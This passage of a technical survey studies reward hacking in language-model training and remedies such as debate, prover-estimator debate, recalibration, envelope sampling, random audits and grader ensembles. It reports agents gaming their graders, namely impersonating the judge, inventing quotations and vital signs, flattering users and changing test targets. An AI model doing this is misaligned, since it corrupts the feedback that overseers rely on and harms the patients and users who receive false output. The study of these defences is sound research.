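In three of five model pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often the judge rejected right ones. In the other two, debate was no better than consultancy. The critic in those pairings was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a critic helps only if it can spot errors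 that the judge misses.

Elasky and colleagues did not train any agents. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an objection before the judge voted and received 1 − r.

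| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it eventually added remarks impersonating the judge or the critic to almost every solution. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the solver did not learn these tricks. But these debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower optimisation may explain part of the delay before any exploitation.

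The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. This bias helped only the critic, since its reward always came from votes against the solution. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting objections to between 50 and 150 words, though a short limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

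A solver can keep improving against a critic that nearly always wins, as long as correct solutions still win slightly more often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent experiments in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but because its reward was 1 − r, it learned to object to them anyway. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge. Replies made no difference in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, so they may matter mainly when an opponent has learned to make false claims and would otherwise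 have the last word.

### Paying one agent to find the other's inconsistencies

Long arguments create a further problem for debate. A dishonest agent can split a false claim into many subclaims, so that at least one must be false but neither side can tell which. For example, it can argue that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test may show that the number is not prime, but finding the false subclaim requires factoring the number, which can be practically impossible. If the opponent has to point to the error, it loses despite being right.

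Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, gives the opponent a different task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version. One agent, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the answer and the subclaims. In each round, the prover predicts whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, then chooses a subclaim to examine next. This continues until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

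Apart from a scale factor that grows from round to round, the prover's reward in each round is

s × (v − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and s is 1 if the prover said p was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To find v, the protocol draws a truth value for each subclaim from the estimator's probabilities, and sets v to 1 if the claim would be true given those values and 0 if not. In the last round, v is the human verdict. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

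Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.6. A prover that says the 0.9 is too high gains 0.3 on average. If the estimator's probabilities are consistent, the prover gains nothing on average by saying they are too high or too low.

This protects an estimator that knows an argument is wrong but cannot find the error. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9. Any subclaim the prover picks has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so its average gain is zero.

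The prover also gets an initial reward proportional to the estimator's probability for its answer, so this is another case where a grader's probability is the reward. For that reward to favour right answers, the estimator's errors must average out over any pattern the prover can detect. This requirement is close to multicalibration, with those patterns as the groups.

### The stability condition

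An honest prover can rely on winning only if small errors about the subclaims do not overturn its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being misjudged.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a proof needs all of its 100 steps, one wrong step overturns it, so ρ is 100.

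The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is only 1/256, so the estimator's errors must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. The bound on the computation the estimator needs also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but the estimator can still prevent a dishonest prover from profiting on average. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of being judged wrongly.

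The theorem describes the best strategies in the game, but training may not find them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both roles using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the estimator on the Brier loss, but its score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and in the main run its behaviour barely differed from the base policy's. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

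Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and do not think the failures refute the theory. Small models and noisy verdicts on the final subclaims may also have contributed. Because the prover hardly learned anything, the experiment could not test whether the protocol stops an agent that has learned to hide its errors.

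## What repairs the incentive, and at what cost?

The cheapest repair leaves the grader as it is and corrects its numbers afterwards. The designer labels some responses as good or bad, then fits two constants, a slope s and a shift t, in

log-odds of the corrected probability = s × log-odds of the reported probability + t.

Fitting means choosing the constants that make the labels most probable. Agnihotri and Kapoor's correction has this form, and temperature scaling is the special case where t is zero.

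### What a two-parameter fit can correct

Multiplying the grader's log-odds by a fitted slope below 1 undoes uniform overconfidence, and a slope above 1 undoes shrinkage in log-odds. The fit corrects linear compression of the probabilities only roughly, because that error is not linear in log-odds. If a grader shrinks every probability's distance from 0.5 to a quarter of its size, 0.70 becomes 0.55 and 0.90 becomes 0.60. A slope of 4.2 turns the 0.55 back into 0.70 but raises the 0.60 only to 0.85.

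Like temperature scaling, a fit with a positive slope leaves best-of-N's choices unchanged. If the reward is the log-odds, it just rescales β. The fit matters more when the reward is the probability itself, because it then removes the curvature that made the agent gamble or play safe and restores the right cut-off for abstaining.

No correction that uses only the score can fix an error that differs between responses with the same score. The grader that overrates fluent responses and underrates plain ones is already calibrated overall, so the best slope is 1 and the best shift is 0, which leaves the error unchanged. Multicalibration can remove it, but only if the designer thinks to check calibration separately for fluent and plain responses.

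Disguised compliance is a different case because it had its own score, 0.99, while refusals got 0.95. A correction with a positive slope cannot reverse that order. A more flexible correction could reverse it by replacing each score with the fraction of labelled responses at that score that are good, which would turn 0.99 into about 0.05. But this requires labelled examples of disguised compliance, and a random sample may contain none if such responses are rare.

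### Which responses to label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study how to choose the responses to label. In their procedure, the designer draws responses from some distribution, labels them, uses the labels to correct the judge, and then trains the agent against the corrected judge. They measure the result by its regret, which is how far the agent falls short of one trained on the true reward, counting the KL penalty. They prove that, under exact KL-regularised training,

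regret ≤ (β / 2) × coverage × recalibration error.

The recalibration error is the variance of the gap between the true reward and the corrected one, taken over the distribution that the labels came from. A gap that is the same for every response therefore adds nothing to it. Coverage is the largest factor by which training on the corrected reward, the true reward or any weighted average of the two could make a response more common than it is in that distribution. The bound is therefore very weak if some response is very rare in the labelled sample but training could make it common.

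Suppose a base policy gives a good response 99% of the time and each of ten bad responses 0.1% of the time. The judge scores every bad response 0.5 higher than the good one, and each label corrects the score of one response. If the designer leaves one bad response unlabelled, the optimal agent at β = 20 gives that response 96% of the time, 957 times as often as the base policy does. Finding all ten by labelling the base policy's output takes about 2,900 draws on average. Drawing evenly from all eleven responses would take about 32. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that when each label corrects only one response, no distribution can do much better in general than an even one.

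Their method, envelope sampling, comes close to that even spread without information about which responses are bad. For each response, it finds the highest probability the agent could give that response if trained on a reward function within a certain distance of the judge's. The envelope is these probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

The envelope depends only on the agent trained against the uncorrected judge. It is each response's probability under that agent, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer responses, up to a cap. In practice, the designer trains a throwaway agent against the flawed judge, samples responses from it, and keeps each one with a probability proportional to its weight. The throwaway agent already produces many of the responses that the judge overrates, and the weights stop its most common response from crowding out the others.

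### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on clinical notes that an agent, Qwen3-4B, wrote from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored how complete each note was, partly by whether it recorded vital signs. In one transcript the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The agent wrote down a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other invented readings, and the judge gave the note full marks.

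GPT-5.6 Terra assessed eight notes in place of physicians. Another model then rewrote the judge's marking scheme based on those assessments. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
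| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training. The difference between the two marking schemes was smaller than the results suggest. In the published examples, both schemes allowed the judge to credit only vital signs from the transcript. Invented readings scored zero under the scheme based on envelope samples, but only reduced the score under the one based on the base policy's notes.

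The second experiment needed no training, because every response was one of two answers and the optimal policy could be calculated exactly. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time after optimisation against the uncorrected judge at β = 4.

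| Source of the labels | Error after 256 draws | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Agent optimised against the judge | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Most of the benefit came from sampling the optimised agent, which is roughly what developers do when they collect new human labels between rounds of training. On the clinical notes, skipping the weights worked at least as well as using them. After 64 updates, three or more invented vital signs appeared in 1 of 192 notes without the weights, 4 with them, and 29 with base-policy labels. The weights mattered in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad responses by different amounts. The optimised agent mostly gave the most overrated response, so its samples rarely included the other three.

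The theory behind the envelope assumes that the true reward lies close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say typically cannot be verified. A designer has to choose how far apart the two can be, and the guarantee no longer holds if the actual gap is larger. Keeping samples according to their weight can also take a lot of computation. In one simulation, it would have taken about 240,000 draws to accept a single sample. An alternative, training with a bonus for rare responses, has worked only in small problems where every response can be listed.

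### The random audit

Labels collected before training can correct only the errors that they reveal. A random audit during training removes the incentive to exploit errors that nobody has found. After the agent has written a response, the trainer checks its true outcome c with probability α. The reward is

- p if there is no check;
- p + (c − p)/α if there is one.

If the response is good with probability q, the reward after a check averages p + (q − p)/α. The expected reward is therefore

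(1 − α)p + α[p + (q − p)/α] = p + (q − p) = q.

The grader's number cancels, so the expected reward equals the true probability whatever errors the grader makes. The designer does not need to know whether the grader overrates length, fluency or something else. The decision to check must not depend on the outcome, and the agent must not be able to tell in advance which responses will be checked.

With α = 0.05, a response that the grader scores at 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if it isn't checked, 2.9 if a check finds it good and −17.1 if a check finds it bad. If it has a 70% chance of being good, its average reward is 0.7. Dividing by α is essential because only replacing p with the outcome on checked responses would give an average reward of (1 − α)p + αq, which removes just 5% of the grading error.

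The price is noise. The audit adds a term that is zero without a check and (c − p)/α with one. Its mean is q − p and its mean square is B/α, where B is the expected Brier loss, the average of (c − p)². The variance of the reward is therefore

B/α − (p − q)².

With α = 0.05 and B = 0.1, the first term is 2 and the second is at most 0.1, so the standard deviation is about 1.4, which is larger than the range of the true probability. If the trainer checked every response, the variance would be q(1 − q), which here is at most 0.1.

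Averaging over n responses reduces the variance to about B/(αn), where αn is the expected number of checks. To compare two kinds of response with a standard error of 0.05, the trainer needs about 80 checks of each kind, or about 1,600 responses of each kind at α = 0.05. A grader with a lower Brier loss reduces the number of checks needed. If the grader always outputs 0.5, its Brier loss is 0.25 and the trainer needs about 200 checks of each kind.

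Averaging also makes the audit better suited to training than to selection. If 5% of responses were audited, best-of-N with four responses would have no audited response in 81% of groups and would fall back on the grader's scores. Capping the reward would limit the damage from extreme log-odds, but it would bring back the bias by shrinking the rare large penalties that offset the undeserved rewards.

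### Where the estimator comes from

Statisticians have long used the same correction to estimate averages. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) applies it to choosing actions from logged data, which records results only for the actions taken. The estimate starts from a predicted reward and adds a reweighted correction wherever the actual reward was observed. It is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are accurate. In a random audit the weights are exact, because the trainer sets α. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) brings this approach to language model training.

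Recent work uses the correction mostly to evaluate models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which subtracts a judge's average error on a labelled sample from its average verdict. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the reweighted form to human audits of agents and recommends it as the default when there is money for human labels. A few hundred checks may be enough to estimate the one average an evaluator needs, but the noise matters more to a trainer, who has to work out which of many behaviours is better.

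### Random audits in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant training experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on number puzzles, using an automatic test to check the programs it wrote. The model could pass the test by changing the puzzle's target number, but a stronger check could detect this. At the start, about a quarter of responses cheated this way.

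An honest solution earned a reward of 1.2 and an ordinary failure earned 0.2. The audit checked 28% of the responses that passed the test. In most runs, the penalty was set so that cheating would earn −0.8 on average. Since most cheating went unchecked and earned 1.2, each cheating response that was caught had to receive −5.94 in those runs. The table shows how common cheating was in the last ten of 40 training steps. Each figure comes from a single run.

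| Average reward for cheating | Division by the group's standard deviation | Responses that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | No | 0.8% |
| −0.8 | Yes | 19.1% |
| 0.2 | No | 14.7% |

In the second row, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation undermines the audit. One reward of −5.94 greatly increases that standard deviation, and in a group of eight no advantage can fall below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven responses get positive or only slightly negative advantages, including any that cheated without being caught.

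The third row is closer to the audit derived above, because cheating earns its true value on average, the same as an ordinary failure. That removes the incentive to cheat, but in a group with no honest solution, nothing makes cheating less likely. An extra penalty reduces cheating faster, but the reward then no longer equals the true value.

Li and colleagues also measured how the noise affects accuracy by comparing the random audit with a targeted one. The targeted audit checked the same share of passing responses, but it started with the groups in which the fewest had passed and did not reweight. Both audits nearly eliminated cheating, but across three seeds, accuracy on new puzzles was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points higher with the targeted audit. Checking every passing response gave about the same accuracy as the targeted audit, so the random audit's lower accuracy came from noise in its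 reward and not from the reward's average value. However, the targeted audit is not guaranteed to be right on average, and it failed to stop cheating on a set of programming problems when only 10% of passing responses were checked.

### When true outcomes are unavailable

Repairing the incentive requires some true labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method relying only on a checking program's own verdicts can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without losing correct ones. Two accounts of which accepted answers are right can produce exactly the same training record, so any update that removes errors under one account removes correct answers under the other.

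In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a string of digits, and the program checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the program accepted 99.4% of answers but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised accuracy to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. Their correction, which differs from the reward derived above, lowers the probability of the errors the audit finds, in a direction chosen not to slow the rise in accepted answers. It may also be fragile. When Li and colleagues tried the original version on their puzzles, the agent collapsed within one step, and they had to adapt the correction.

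For many tasks, nobody can check the true outcome. The effects of medical advice may take years to appear, and people disagree about whether a borderline response is harmful. In these cases the auditor is a person or a stronger model, and the agent's expected reward is the probability that the auditor approves. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) makes this explicit for a system that sends every flagged answer and a random share of the others to a judge. Reweighting the judged answers gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's verdicts, but those verdicts may differ from the truth.

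Such an audit replaces the grader's errors with the auditor's, which can still be a large improvement. If an auditor approves every safe response and half of the unsafe ones, disguised compliance earns 0.525 on average and a refusal earns 0.975, so the agent learns to refuse. But if the auditor misses the same unsafe responses as the grader, the audit confirms the grader's errors.

Auditing only the problems that come with an answer key leaves the others with no chance of being checked, so the derivation does not cover them. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) deals with a milder version of this problem, in which people labelled a sample that was not random. It estimates the weights from the data, so the result depends on how good those estimates are.

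### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A designer without true labels can compare several graders and distrust scores where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up, where a larger reward model stands in for human judgment. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

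Best-of-N showed no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 draws when it used the lowest score or the variance penalty. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the final true reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single model, but the average alone did not prevent a decline. Under PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty slowed the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

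Coste and colleagues also state that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. If four graders give disguised compliance 0.99 and a fifth gives it 0.20, the lowest score is 0.20 and the agent learns to refuse. If all five give it 0.99, the lowest score is 0.99 and the variance is zero, so neither method changes the reward. The earlier jury of five judges failed in the same way when its members rejected the same correct answers.

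Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for how much shared errors limit an ensemble. They consider questions with two possible answers, and assume that each model's log-odds for the right answer have a mean of 1 and normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. If the errors of any two models have correlation η, an equally weighted pool of m models chooses the right answer with probability

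Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, the accuracies are as follows.

| Number of models | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 5 | 87% | 74% |
| 25 | 99% | 76% |

When judge models have a correlation of 0.5, adding more of them cannot raise accuracy above 76%. The correlation between real judges can be much higher on the responses that matter. For example, three judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors.

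Making the graders differ more from one another costs money. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work found ensembles more effective when each member is pretrained separately, and pretraining is by far the most expensive stage. The paper's own method instead puts three small output layers on one shared network. It did about as well as three separate reward models in the paper's test, but every error in the shared network affects all three scores.

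More recent uncertainty penalties depend on the same condition. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward where an agent's value estimates disagree or where annotators do. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. The method relies on measured uncertainty being high wherever the reward is far wrong, which is not the case for errors that all the graders share.

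Penalising disagreement between graders can also steer the agent away from proofs that are more likely to be correct. Suppose an unusual proof has a 0.9 chance of being correct. Four of five graders give it 0.95, but the fifth is unfamiliar with the method and gives it 0.50. A standard proof has a 0.7 chance of being correct, and all five graders give it 0.70. The unusual proof earns more if the reward is the average score, 0.86, but less if the reward is the lowest score. An agent trained on the lowest score therefore learns to write proofs that graders can easily agree on.

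Disagreement may be more useful for deciding what to audit. The reward stays unbiased if the audit probability α varies between responses, as long as the trainer knows each α and none is zero. For a fixed number of audits, the noise is smallest when α is proportional to the square root of the expected Brier loss. If that loss is 0.01 on half of the responses and 0.19 on the rest, auditing 1.9% of the first half and 8.1% of the second adds 28% less noise than auditing 5% of both. In simulations, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) found that adaptive audits cost about 10% less than fixed-rate audits for the same accuracy in picking the best option, which the biased judge alone never picked.

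But the trainer has to estimate the Brier loss, and graders that share an error will agree and appear reliable. Disguised compliance would then get the lower rate of 1.9%. Its expected reward would still be 0.05, but the variance would be about 49, compared with 18 at a rate of 5%. Nearly all of these responses would earn 0.99, and the agent would learn that they are bad only from a very large penalty on about one in 54.
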